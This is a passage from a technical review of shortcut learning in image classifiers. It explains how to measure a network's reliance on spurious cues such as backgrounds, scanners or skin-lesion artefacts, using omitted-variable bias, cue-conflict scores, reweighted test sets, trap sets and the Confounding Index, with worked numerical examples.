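The best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor. Suppose the only useful information in an image is a sign of disease that only a good enough scanner can show. Changing the scanner can make the sign disappear, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and give every patient the same score. Diagnosing the disease whenever the sign is visible would work better in every hospital. Veitch and colleagues prove that this disadvantage vanishes if the association is purely spurious and every value of the cue occurs with more than one label. The best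 invariant predictor then also has the best worst-case performance over all the settings the theorem covers.

### Omitted variable bias

Regression analysts have long known a related problem. If an analysis leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and correlates with the variables it includes, the included variables get the credit for its effect. This is omitted variable bias, and Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that shortcut learning is the same thing. They assume that the expected label is a sum,

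E[Y | X, Z] = b0 + fX(X) + fZ(Z),

where b0 is the average label, fX(X) is the image's contribution, and fZ(Z) is the cue's contribution beyond what the image accounts for. Both contributions average zero. A network that sees only the image and minimises squared error learns the expected label given the image:

E[Y | X] = E[ E[Y | X, Z] | X ]
= b0 + fX(X) + E[ fZ(Z) | X ].

The last term is the bias. It is the best guess, from the image alone, at the cue's own effect. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper makes the same argument about log-odds.)

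The paper's motivating example is predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex correlates with misuse for social reasons, so a network that can infer sex from a scan will assign a higher risk to any brain that looks male. Suppose half the people in a study are men, being male raises the risk by 0.1 and being female lowers it by 0.1, and the signs of misuse in the brain are equally common in both sexes. If p is the probability that a scan belongs to a man, the bias is 0.1p − 0.1(1 − p).

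| What the scan reveals about sex | p for a male-looking scan | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | +0.10 |
| Something | 0.8 | +0.06 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |

In the middle row, a woman with a male-looking scan also gets the extra 0.06, but her sex lowers her risk by 0.1, so her score is 0.16 too high. If the scan reveals everything, each person's score equals their true risk, and the bias is only an error about what the brain contributes. That error matters to a researcher studying the brain, or in a country where men and women drink alike.

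The image's own contribution, fX(X), may also depend on the cue, Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues split this contribution into a mediated part, E[fX(X) | Z], and a residual part. Suppose a visible loss of brain tissue raises the risk by 0.2, its absence lowers the risk by 0.2, and 60% of men and 40% of women have it. The mediated part is then +0.04 for men and −0.04 for women. The residual part of the 0.2 is therefore 0.16 for a man with tissue loss and 0.24 for a woman with tissue loss.

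The two definitions give different results if sex is a cause of the tissue loss. A network that has learned fX exactly still has no omitted variable bias, but it isn't counterfactually invariant, because some of the men would not have lost the tissue had they been women.

### Why removing the correlation does not remove the bias

Many methods for dealing with confounding make the predictions uncorrelated with the cue. One way is to subtract from each prediction the average prediction for people of the same sex. For example, if 80% of men and 20% of women have male-looking scans, the bias in the middle row of the table (+0.06 for a male-looking scan and −0.06 for a female-looking one) averages +0.036 among men and −0.036 among women. Subtracting these averages leaves the following bias.

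| | Male-looking scan | Female-looking scan |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.024 | −0.096 |
| Women | +0.096 | −0.024 |

The bias now averages zero within each sex, so it no longer correlates with sex. But a man with a male-looking scan still scores 0.12 higher than a man with a female-looking one, and the same is true among women.

Other methods impose the condition during training. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the result then differs from both fX and its residual part whenever there is a mediated part. This is a different problem, though they tend not to distinguish the two. In the example with male-looking scans, the network can give men and women the same average score only by scoring both kinds of scan alike, which removes the bias. (This holds generally in the paper's model if the network can represent any function of the image.) But if tissue loss is more common in men, a network that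 has learned fX exactly still violates the condition. It could satisfy the condition by ignoring tissue loss, which is a real sign of misuse, or by adding a little to the score of every female-looking scan, which would use the cue.

One method gives the model the cue as a separate input. It first trains a network in the ordinary way, then uses held-out images to refit only the last layer together with a term for the cue. Training everything at once works poorly on small samples, because a flexible network can reproduce any function of the cue on its training images. The data then can't determine whether the network or the cue term accounts for the predictions.

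Pfeuffer and colleagues tested this on simulated images with three grey areas. The cue partly determined the brightness of two areas, and the outcome depended on one of these two, on the third area and on the cue itself. For networks trained on the images alone, the error in the estimate of fX levelled off as the data grew, at a value that rose with the strength of the cue's own effect on the outcome. Removing the correlation afterwards also left a persistent bias. When the cue was included, the error kept falling as the data grew.

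The method failed to recover fX when the cue could be determined perfectly from the image, because no amount of data can then separate the effect of having a male-looking brain from the effect of being male. Random errors in the recorded cue also left some of the bias uncorrected, regardless of sample size.

A test on real images used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict high alcohol consumption. The training data was resampled so that sex predicted drinking, and in one version age did too. On a test set where age did not predict drinking, the ordinary network had an AUC of about 0.70 when trained without the age effect and about 0.62 when trained with it. Controlling for age recovered most of the difference, but only if the two stages of training used separate images.

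This experiment shows that the method can improve predictions, but it can't show that the estimate of fX is right, because nobody knows the true fX for real brains. The researchers had also chosen to treat sex as the signal and age as the confounder. When they controlled for both, most of the model's predictive power disappeared.

### Following the cue when it conflicts with the core feature

Under a behavioural definition, a network relies on a cue if its prediction follows that cue when the cues in an image conflict. The best-known test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score, called shape bias, as n_s / (n_t + n_s), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of pictures that the network classifies by shape and by texture. The score excludes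 pictures that the network classifies as something else. If a network chose the shape for 100 of the test's 1,280 pictures, the texture for 300 and neither for 880, its shape bias would be 25%, based on less than a third of the pictures.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give a more formal version for tasks with two labels. They compare pairs of images. In Waterbirds, one set of pairs would have the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and the other would have different kinds of bird on the same background. For each set they define

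S = P(the predictions agree) − P(the labels agree),

and the shortcut bias is (S_core − S_cue) / 2, where S_cue is for the pairs that differ in the cue and S_core for those that differ in the core feature. If the core feature always matches the label, this is the average of two error rates. One is how often the network gives different answers for two birds of the same kind, and the other is how often it gives the same answer for two birds of different kinds. The background rule has a shortcut bias of 1, and a perfect classifier has a shortcut bias of 0.

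### Cases that separate the definitions

A cue can shift a network's scores without changing any decision. Suppose a network gives pneumonia patients a score of 0.8 on the portable machine and 0.7 on the fixed one, gives everyone else 0.3 and 0.2, and flags scores above 0.5. Its decisions are all correct and counterfactually invariant, and its shortcut bias is zero, but its scores still depend on the machine. If the hospital raised the threshold to 0.75 to reduce its workload, the network would miss every pneumonia patient on the fixed machine. Veitch and colleagues measured both how often the predicted label changed and how far the predicted probability moved.

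Other cues stay predictive wherever the model is used, as age does for Alzheimer's disease. A network that infers age from a brain scan and uses it to predict the disease isn't invariant to age, and it has omitted variable bias if age adds to the risk beyond what the scan shows of the disease. But Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails to transfer, and by that definition the network isn't using one. Even an optimal classifier would use age here, so some researchers measure reliance relative to such a classifier. It seems best to treat reliance as a fact about the network and to ask separately whether it does harm, which depends on where the network will be used and for what purpose.

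Accuracy can also fall when a network doesn't use the cue. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), on detecting faked speech, points out that a change in recording conditions degrades almost any model, and it treats fragility as a symptom of a shortcut, not its definition. Suppose the pneumonia detector finds 45% of cases on a sharp X-ray machine and 20% on a blurry one, with 5% false alarms on both. It never uses blur as evidence about the disease, but changing the machine changes some of its predictions, so it fails counterfactual invariance. The additive model doesn't fit this case either, because the absence of a shadow is weaker evidence against pneumonia on a blurry image than on a sharp one.

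Errors unrelated to the cue distort the shortcut bias of Li and colleagues more seriously. A network that makes such errors at a rate e still has a shortcut bias of 2e(1 − e), or 0.18 for an error rate of 10%. Li and colleagues prove that every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut feature, but their proof uses the classifier's own output as the feature. They also report that adding noise to coloured digits increased the shortcut bias towards colour, but some of that increase may just reflect the extra mistakes that noise causes.

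The problem also arises in less extreme cases. With the four Waterbirds groups weighted equally, the concept-based model from the first section has a shortcut bias of 0.27, but a network with the same average accuracy and no difference between the groups would have a shortcut bias of 0.24. The pattern of accuracies across the groups is more informative than the shortcut bias. The two low accuracies seem to be for the conflicting groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, as one would expect if the model uses the background as evidence. If water simply made birds harder to recognise, accuracy would be lower on water for both kinds of bird.

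Experiments that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy are similarly ambiguous. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that when shape and texture conflict in a picture, a network may follow texture only because it is so conspicuous there. So they suppressed one feature at a time in ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

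But shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing does. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated the damage from each edit by measuring how much it reduced the separation between categories in a fixed set of hand-designed image features. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. At equal estimated damage, all five of the convolutional networks they tested (the family that includes ResNet-50) kept less accuracy under blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture. This reverses the earlier conclusion, but Jiang and colleagues also disrupted shape in a different way, and their estimate of damage depends on the features they chose.

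## Test sets in which the correlation is changed

Removing texture or shape from an image can damage the rest of it by an unknown amount. Researchers can also measure reliance without altering the images, by changing how often each combination of cue and label appears in the test set. They train a network once and score it on three test sets: one where the cue agrees with the label as often as in training, one where the two are uncorrelated, and one where the correlation is reversed. A network that uses the cue should do worse as the correlation weakens, and worst when it is reversed.

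### Accuracy at any correlation

Overall accuracy is the average of the four group accuracies, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose that a share q of the images in each class is aligned, with the same q for both classes. Then

accuracy = q · A_aligned + (1 − q) · A_conflicting,

where A_aligned is the average accuracy in the two aligned groups, with each class weighted by its share of the test set, and A_conflicting is the same average for the two conflicting groups.

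The formula holds only if accuracy within each group stays the same when q changes. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of test distributions that meets this condition. The distributions differ only in P(Z | Y), the frequency of each cue value within each class. They have the same class frequencies and the same P(X | Y, Z), the distribution of images within each group. A fixed network therefore has the same accuracy in a given group throughout the family, and only the groups' weights in the formula change.

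For example, take a network that is right on 97% of aligned images and 65% of conflicting ones.

| Test set | Aligned share q | Correlation r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.954 |
| Uncorrelated | 0.50 | 0 | 0.810 |
| Reversed | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0.666 |

If both classes and both cue values are equally common, the correlation r between cue and label is 2q − 1. Putting q = (1 + r)/2 into the formula gives

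accuracy = 0.81 + 0.16r,

where 0.81 is the average of the two accuracies and 0.16 is half the difference between them.

Two accuracies therefore determine the whole line, so a researcher can measure accuracy in each group of a single test set and calculate the overall accuracy for any q, without assembling a separate test set for each correlation. Weighting the images gives the same result. In a balanced test set with 95% aligned images, giving each conflicting image a weight of 10 (0.5/0.05) and each aligned image a weight of 0.53 (0.5/0.95) yields the accuracy for uncorrelated data. Makar and colleagues use such weights to train and select their networks. The method fails if a group is empty and is unreliable if a group is nearly empty, because the result then depends heavily on a few images.

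Makar and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds, with gulls as the waterbirds and warblers as the landbirds. In one experiment the background matched the bird in 90% of the training images, and in another it was uncorrelated with the bird. They tested each network on test sets with many different correlations and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. After correlated training, their method had its largest advantage over ordinary training at test correlations far from the training value. After uncorrelated training, every method they compared, including ordinary training, produced networks that were robust to changes in the correlation. This second result is a useful control, because if images where the background didn't match the bird were simply harder, the networks trained without the correlation should have struggled with them too.

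### AUC follows a curve

Many medical studies report AUC, which doesn't vary linearly with q, the probability that an image is aligned. AUC compares a random positive image with a random negative one, and each may or may not be aligned, so there are four kinds of pair.

| Positive image | Negative image | Share of pairs | Cue in this pair | AUC in an invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | q² | Helps | 0.99 |
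| Aligned | Conflicting | q(1 − q) | Same in both images | 0.85 |
| Conflicting | Aligned | q(1 − q) | Same in both images | 0.85 |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | (1 − q)² | Misleads | 0.45 |

The overall AUC is the sum of the four AUCs, each multiplied by its share of pairs, so it is a quadratic function of q. In the example it is 0.975 at q = 0.95, 0.785 at q = 0.5 (no correlation) and 0.489 at q = 0.05. Linear interpolation between AUCs at two correlations would therefore be inaccurate. Between the first and last values, it would give 0.732 at q = 0.5 instead of 0.785.

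In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on data in which 95% of the images were aligned and the classes were equally common. They measured AUC on three kinds of test set, including the original set that came with the data and a reversed set in which 5% of the images were aligned.

| Task | Cue | Original | Uncorrelated | Reversed |
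|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit below 5, or 5 and above (Morpho-MNIST) | Thickness of the line | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Fluid around the lungs (CheXpert X-rays) | Patient's sex | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Deposits under the retina (OCT eye scans) | Simulated scanner noise | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

These results come from training without any countermeasure. They may overstate what happens in an ordinary classifier, because Müller and Berens also trained each network to predict the cue from a separate part of its last layer.

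The X-ray network had learned considerably more than the patient's sex, even though its AUC on the reversed set was only 0.46. A network that detected only sex would have an AUC of 0.50 on the uncorrelated set and 0.05 on the reversed one. If the aligned share is the same for patients with and without fluid, the observed AUCs of 0.79 on the uncorrelated set and 0.46 on the reversed one are possible only if the network ranks patients of the same sex correctly at least about 86% of the time. The researchers also trained a network on data rebalanced by repeating images from the rare groups, and its AUC on the uncorrelated set was 0.88. The ordinary network had therefore probably learned to recognise the fluid about as well, but shifted its scores so much for one sex that comparisons between men and women came out wrong.

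In the eye scans, reversing the cue exposed differences between training methods that did not show up when the cue was absent. All ten methods in the comparison had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on the original test scans, none of which contain the simulated noise. On the reversed set, their AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

### Gap, slope and worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually reduce these results to one number, such as the gap, the slope or the drop under reversal. The gap is A_aligned − A_conflicting. The slope is the change in accuracy per unit of correlation, which is half the gap when classes and cues are balanced. The drop under reversal is the accuracy on a test set with aligned share q minus the accuracy on one with aligned share 1 − q, which equals (2q − 1) times the gap. For accuracy, these three measures therefore differ only in scale. Worst-group accuracy is a different measure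 and can rank networks in the opposite order.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in both aligned groups | 97% | 80% |
| Accuracy in both conflicting groups | 65% | 60% |
| Gap, in points | 32 | 20 |
| Drop from q = 0.95 to q = 0.05, in points | 28.8 | 18 |
| Slope, in points per unit of r | 16 | 10 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the reversed set | 66.6% | 61% |

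Network B relies less on the cue as measured by the gap, the drop and the slope. Network A has better worst-group accuracy and is more accurate than B at every possible correlation, so it is the better network to use. The gap is the appropriate measure of how much the cue changes a network's accuracy, but a network that guesses at random has a gap of zero.

Makar and colleagues left most women without pneumonia out of a training set of chest X-rays, so that 90% of the women in it had the disease and 10% of the men did. They then measured AUC on test data with the same proportions and on test data where half of each sex had pneumonia.

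| Training method | AUC, same correlation | AUC, no correlation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Reweighted | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in error between parts of the training data, had the smallest drop of the three but the lowest AUC on uncorrelated data. The reweighted network lost nearly twice as much as the ordinary one and still finished ahead of it. (The ordinary network's figures are rough, with standard errors above 0.06 over five repetitions. It is also odd that ordinary training did so much worse than reweighting on data like its own training data, which suggests that the training was unstable.)

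The ranking of methods can also change with the level of correlation in the test set. The X-ray comparison by Müller and Berens included a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which is meant to separate disease information from sex information. The penalty lowered AUC on the uncorrelated set from 0.79 to 0.74 and raised it on the reversed set from 0.46 to 0.49. The rise is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.04 between training runs, so it could be due to chance.

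Worst-group accuracy also falls if water makes both kinds of bird harder to see. If the effect is the same for both and the classes are equal in size, the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy stays at zero, because water lowers accuracy for one aligned group and one conflicting group. However, the gap doesn't show how errors are divided between the two kinds of bird. Conflicting accuracies of 95% and 35% average to 65%, the same as two groups at 65% each, although almost all the errors in the first case are on one kind of bird. Reporting all four group accuracies avoids both problems and takes little more space.

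A network can use the cue and still have a gap of zero. For example, the network from the last section that flagged patients with either the printed marker or sloping collarbones, but not both, would have no gap.

### How many conflicting images are enough

The conflicting groups are usually the smallest, so they limit the precision of every one of these measures. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

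p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

Researchers use the Waterbirds validation set to choose between networks, but it contains only 133 images of waterbirds on land, compared with 642 in the test set, according to *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026). If a network classifies 60% of these images correctly, the 95% confidence interval is 52% to 68% on the validation set and 56% to 64% on the test set. A difference of two or three points in worst-group validation accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one network is better than another, unless the two make mostly the same errors.

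Adding more aligned images barely narrows the confidence interval for the accuracy gap. If a model scores 97% on 133 aligned images and 65% on 133 conflicting ones, the gap is 32 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±8.6 points. With unlimited aligned images, the interval would still be about ±8.1 points.

Taking the minimum accuracy over groups biases the result downward. If two groups of 133 images both have a true accuracy of 65%, the lower of the two measured accuracies will, by chance, be about 2.3 points too low on average. The bias grows with the number of groups.

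The interval also assumes that the images are independent, but the CheXpert test set used by Müller and Berens has 2,183 images from 827 patients. A network tends to classify two X-rays of the same person either both correctly or both incorrectly, so resampling whole patients is a safer way to estimate the uncertainty. A confidence interval for one network also doesn't include the differences between training runs. On the reversed eye scans, the AUC of the ordinary networks had a standard deviation of 0.15 over five runs, larger than most of the effects anyone would want to detect there.

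### Trap sets for skin lesions

Researchers can fully control the correlation when they paste birds onto backgrounds, but with medical images they usually have to sort existing pictures. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, sorted photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. They marked by hand which of 2,594 images contained each of seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. The artefacts had only modest correlations with malignancy across the whole collection. They then divided the images into a training set and a test set so that the correlations were stronger in each, but with opposite signs. They call the result a trap set, because a network that learns the artefacts in training will do badly in the test.

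An Inception-v4 network had an AUC of 0.526 on the trap test images, and a smaller ResNet-18 had 0.447. They scored 0.785 and 0.722 on dermatoscope images from a teaching atlas, a separate collection with many difficult cases. Networks normally do worse on an unfamiliar collection than on held-out images from their own. These two did better on the atlas, which is good evidence that the trap correlations caused the low scores, not an inability to recognise lesions.

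*Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) makes the strength of the trap adjustable. At level 0, the images are divided at random. At level 1, the trap procedure places every image, and at levels in between it places each image with the corresponding probability. The correlations between artefact and diagnosis change with the level.

| Artefact | Level 0, training / test | Level 1, training / test |
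|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.142 / 0.162 | 0.352 / −0.335 |
| Dark corner | 0.119 / 0.135 | 0.360 / −0.438 |
| Hair | −0.104 / −0.112 | −0.282 / 0.296 |
| Gel bubble | 0.055 / 0.047 | 0.056 / 0.049 |
| Patches | −0.138 / −0.149 | −0.062 / −0.319 |

The correlations of rulers, dark corners and hair with the diagnosis reverse between training and test, as intended. The correlation for gel bubbles hardly changes, and patches are a stronger sign of a benign lesion in the test set than in training, so a network that had learned to use patches would score higher because of it. A low score on the trap test is therefore the net effect of several changes and can't be attributed to any one artefact.

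At level 1, networks trained in the ordinary way had an AUC of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the skin around each test lesion with noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame, the same networks scored above 0.72. They had evidently learned something about lesions, but the artefacts had a stronger influence on their predictions.

The original trap sets circulate in five numbered versions, supposedly with different amounts of bias. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the versions have statistically similar bias and share many of their images, and used only the first. The versions may have been meant only as repetitions, since the 2020 experiments used five splits of the data that way. Results on the five versions therefore don't show how accuracy changes with correlation. Because the versions share images, the results also aren't independent, and the spread between them probably understates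 the uncertainty. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the validation images are a subset of the training images, which makes them poorly suited to choosing a network.

By their counts, 81% of malignant lesions and 31% of benign ones in version 1's training images have a ruler next to them, compared with 8% and 86% in its test images. A classifier that labeled every lesion with a ruler malignant, and all others benign, would have an AUC of 0.75 on the training images and 0.11 on the test images. The networks of 2020 scored far above 0.11, so they can't have relied on rulers alone. Only 13 malignant lesions in the test images have a ruler. If a network classified 10 of them correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such lesions, computed with a method suited to small samples, would run from about 50% to 92%.

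### Two cues at once

Photographs usually contain more than one cue, so a model can still use the others when a test reverses only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduces a data set called UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a background, and another object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object (such as a fire hydrant for the city or a cow for the country) each match the car's class 95% of the time. Within each class the two cues are independent. The test set contains all combinations of car class, background and object equally often.

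| Background | Object | Share of training set | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 99.2% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 28.4% |

Li and colleagues report these results as gaps below 97.6%, the accuracy with the groups weighted as in training. The gap is 15.3 points for the background, 11.2 for the object and 69.2 for both together, which leaves an accuracy of 28.4%, much worse than guessing. The accuracies in the table are calculated from these figures. The combined gap is far larger than the sum of the separate ones. A plausible reason is that the car and one matching cue together usually outweigh one conflicting cue, whereas two conflicting cues outweigh the car.

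The method for one cue also works for two, with weights on all four rows. If a test set reversed the background correlation but kept the object correlation as it was in training, accuracy would be about 81%. If it reversed both, accuracy would be about 34%. A researcher who knew only about the background would run the first test and conclude that the network was fairly robust.

Worst-group accuracy can miss a change in a single cue's influence, because the worst group is normally the one where both cues conflict. The researchers used group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, with labels for the background only. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy where both cues conflict rose from 29.3% to 39.5%, and the background gap shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points. But the object gap grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points, so reliance on the object increased as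 reliance on the background fell. Worst-group accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement.

Two networks trained on UrbanCars also rank differently by gap than by accuracy. With labels for both cues, training on equal numbers of images from every group gave a combined gap of 6.3 points, while group DRO gave 16.4. But group DRO was right on 75.2% of the images where both cues conflict, compared with 64.8% for the equal-numbers network, because the equal-numbers network was much less accurate to begin with.

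### What else changes with the correlation

All of these calculations attribute a change in accuracy to the correlation between cue and label, but other properties of the test set can change at the same time, and class balance is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a network recognises 95% of landbirds and 70% of waterbirds, whatever the background. Its accuracy is 89% on a test set with 77% landbirds, the proportion in the Waterbirds training set, and 82.5% on one with equal numbers of each class. Balancing both classes and backgrounds would therefore lower its accuracy by almost seven points, even though it ignores the background.

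The sampling proportions in the pneumonia experiment of Makar and colleagues, taken literally, imply that 30% of patients had pneumonia in the correlated data and 50% in the uncorrelated data. This difference in class balance doesn't itself affect AUC. No single q describes the data, because the aligned share was about 75% among patients with pneumonia (women) and 96% among those without it (men). A researcher can still calculate accuracy or AUC for any mixture from the separate groups.

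Aligned and conflicting images can also differ in difficulty. In the hospital where very ill patients get the portable X-ray machine, pneumonia patients on the fixed machine form a conflicting group. They tend to have milder disease, which may be harder to see on any machine. One check is to test a second network that had little reason to learn the cue. If it gets 90% on aligned images and 80% on conflicting ones, then perhaps 10 points of the first network's 32-point gap are due to difficulty. Müller and Berens's rebalanced network can be used this way for the chest X-rays. Its AUC on the reversed set was 0.84, so the images there were not especially hard, and difficulty explains little of the ordinary network's 0.46.

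Sorted data sets are more prone to this problem than composites. When the trap procedure moves lesions with rulers from one set to another, it also moves whatever else is correlated with rulers, perhaps larger lesions or a particular clinic. The test images also differ from one trap level to the next.

Errors in the cue labels make the gap look smaller. If a share e of the images in a balanced test set have the wrong background label, the aligned and conflicting groups are partly mixed up, and the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true one. With 10% errors, a gap of 32 points would appear as 25.6. This matters for the adjustable trap sets, where the researchers used classifiers to label the artefacts in most of the images. An ambiguous cue has a similar effect. Makar and colleagues noticed that some of the usual water backgrounds in Waterbirds mostly show reflections of trees. For their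 main experiments, they chose 200 clear land photographs and 300 clear water photographs and made thousands of backgrounds by rotating them, zooming and changing the brightness.

New backgrounds raise a further difficulty, since they break the correlation and are also unfamiliar. A bachelor's thesis by Hidayat (2026), *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, separates the two effects. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on small photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so that the background alone identified the digit in training. One test set reassigned the familiar backgrounds among the digits, and another used photographs that the network had never seen. These are the accuracies with four backgrounds per digit:

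| | Familiar backgrounds, reassigned | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 37.5% | 45.7% |
| Average of eight networks | 42.1% | 67.6% |

A familiar background on the wrong digit does more harm than an unfamiliar one, presumably because it points to another answer. The measured benefit of averaging also depends on the test set. Averaging eight networks gains 21.9 points on new backgrounds, and so looks like a good remedy for the shortcut, but it gains only 4.6 points when familiar backgrounds are reassigned to other digits.

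Hidayat also measured how often a network followed the background, meaning that it predicted the digit the background belonged to in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, one network followed the background on 26.9% of the reassigned images and got 71.3% right, while the average of eight networks followed it on 16.3% and got 88.4% right. The two figures for the eight networks add up to more than 100%, so some digits must have kept their own backgrounds. If the reassignment was random, about one in ten did, and a network that read every digit correctly would still follow the background on about 10% of the images. The fall from 26.9% to 16.3% would then remove more than half of the excess over 10%.

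*Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) studies the same distinction with photographs and skin lesions. A correlation shift changes how familiar cues are paired with familiar core features. A diversity shift introduces kinds of image absent from training. The researchers put a coloured square at the edge of every training image, with one colour more common in each class. They then tested the networks on four versions of the test images: with the colours assigned as in training, with the same colours assigned differently, with new colours, and with no squares. They repeated each test on unfamiliar kinds of object. For example, a flower class might include orchids, poppies and roses in training, and the unfamiliar images would show sunflowers and tulips.

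Performance depended strongly on how closely colour had matched class in training when the test images contained the training colours, but hardly at all when they had new colours or no squares. The networks had learned to recognise the objects, but also used the squares when the training colours were present. A good score on images without the cue, or with an unfamiliar version of it, is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on the cue. The eye scans without simulated noise led to the same conclusion.

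To compare the two kinds of shift, the researchers retrained the networks at eight strengths of correlation and measured how steeply performance changed.

| Test images | Colours as in training | Same colours, assigned differently |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of object | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 0.98 | 1.10 |

(The slopes are shown as absolute values. Performance rises with the training correlation in the first column of slopes and falls in the other.) The squares mattered somewhat less on unfamiliar objects. Bissoto and colleagues had expected a network to rely more on the square when it couldn't recognise the object, and they interpret the result as lower reliance. The difference may instead come from the score, because AUC depends on how far the square shifts a network's output relative to how widely the outputs vary. If outputs vary more for unfamiliar objects,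 the same shift puts fewer pairs in the wrong order, and the slope is smaller even though the network responds to the square in the same way.

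## Training sets in which the correlation is changed

A second way to study reliance is to train the same architecture on several data sets that differ only in how strongly the cue correlates with the label, test every network on the same images, and record how performance changes. Bissoto and colleagues measured the effect of their coloured squares this way, training networks at eight strengths of correlation. Zech and colleagues did much the same when they varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases.

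The test images stay the same throughout, so the difficulty of the conflicting ones can't explain a gap that grows with the training correlation.

Training networks on datasets that differ in how strongly a cue correlates with the label shows how susceptible a learning procedure (the architecture, pretraining, loss function and amount of data) is to that cue. It does not show how much a particular trained network relies on the cue. A very susceptible procedure can still produce a network that does not rely on the cue if the cue and the label are uncorrelated in its training data.

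### The Confounding Index

The Confounding Index of Ferrari and colleagues condenses a series of retrainings into one number, usually between 0 and 1. It applies to tasks with two labels and a cue with two values. The training sets all have the same size and equal numbers of each label, and they differ in a bias b that runs from 0 to 1. For birds, with 400 images in each training set, the composition would be:

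| Bias b | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 10 | 190 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

With these proportions, b equals the correlation between cue and label.

The researcher trains a classifier at each value of b and measures its AUC on two validation sets. One contains only aligned images, so the cue helps in every pair. The other contains only conflicting images, so the cue misleads in every pair. Plotted against b, the results form two curves, AUC_like and AUC_opp, and the area between them is

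Φ = ∫₀¹ [ AUC_like(b) − AUC_opp(b) ] db.

Suppose both curves start at 0.85 when b = 0. As b increases to 1, AUC_like rises in a straight line to 1.0 and AUC_opp falls in a straight line to 0.25. The area between AUC_like and the starting level is a triangle of ½ × 0.15 = 0.075, and the area between AUC_opp and the starting level is ½ × 0.60 = 0.30. Φ is their sum, 0.375. Both areas are needed because AUC can't exceed 1, so on an easy task AUC_like has almost no room to rise and a strong cue shows up mainly as a fall in AUC_opp.

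Φ counts only if, apart from negligible fluctuations, AUC_like never falls and AUC_opp never rises as b increases. A violation suggests that some other variable differs between the training sets. The researcher also repeats the whole procedure with the correlation reversed, pairing waterbirds with land and landbirds with water, to get a second area, Φ*. If both areas meet the conditions, the index is the larger one. If only one does, the index is that area, and if neither does, the index is undefined.

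The two directions can differ when the cue and the label affect the same part of the image, and taking the maximum of the two gives the worst case. Suppose a disease brightens a region of a scan and one scanner darkens it by the same amount. The two effects cancel in most of the training images if most of the sick patients are on that scanner, but the difference between sick and healthy doubles if most of the healthy patients are on it.

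The two curves can start at different points even if the classifier never treats the cue as evidence of disease. Ferrari and colleagues argue that they should start at the same point, because a classifier trained at b = 0 has no reason to use the cue. But the pneumonia detector that finds 45% of cases on a sharp machine and 20% on a blurry one, with 5% false alarms on both, doesn't treat blur as evidence of disease. Its AUC is still 0.70 when the sick patients are on the sharp machine and the healthy ones are on the blurry machine, and 0.575 when the machines are swapped. If the detector stayed the same at every b, the index would be 0.125. Checking for a gap between the curves at b = 0 would reveal the problem.

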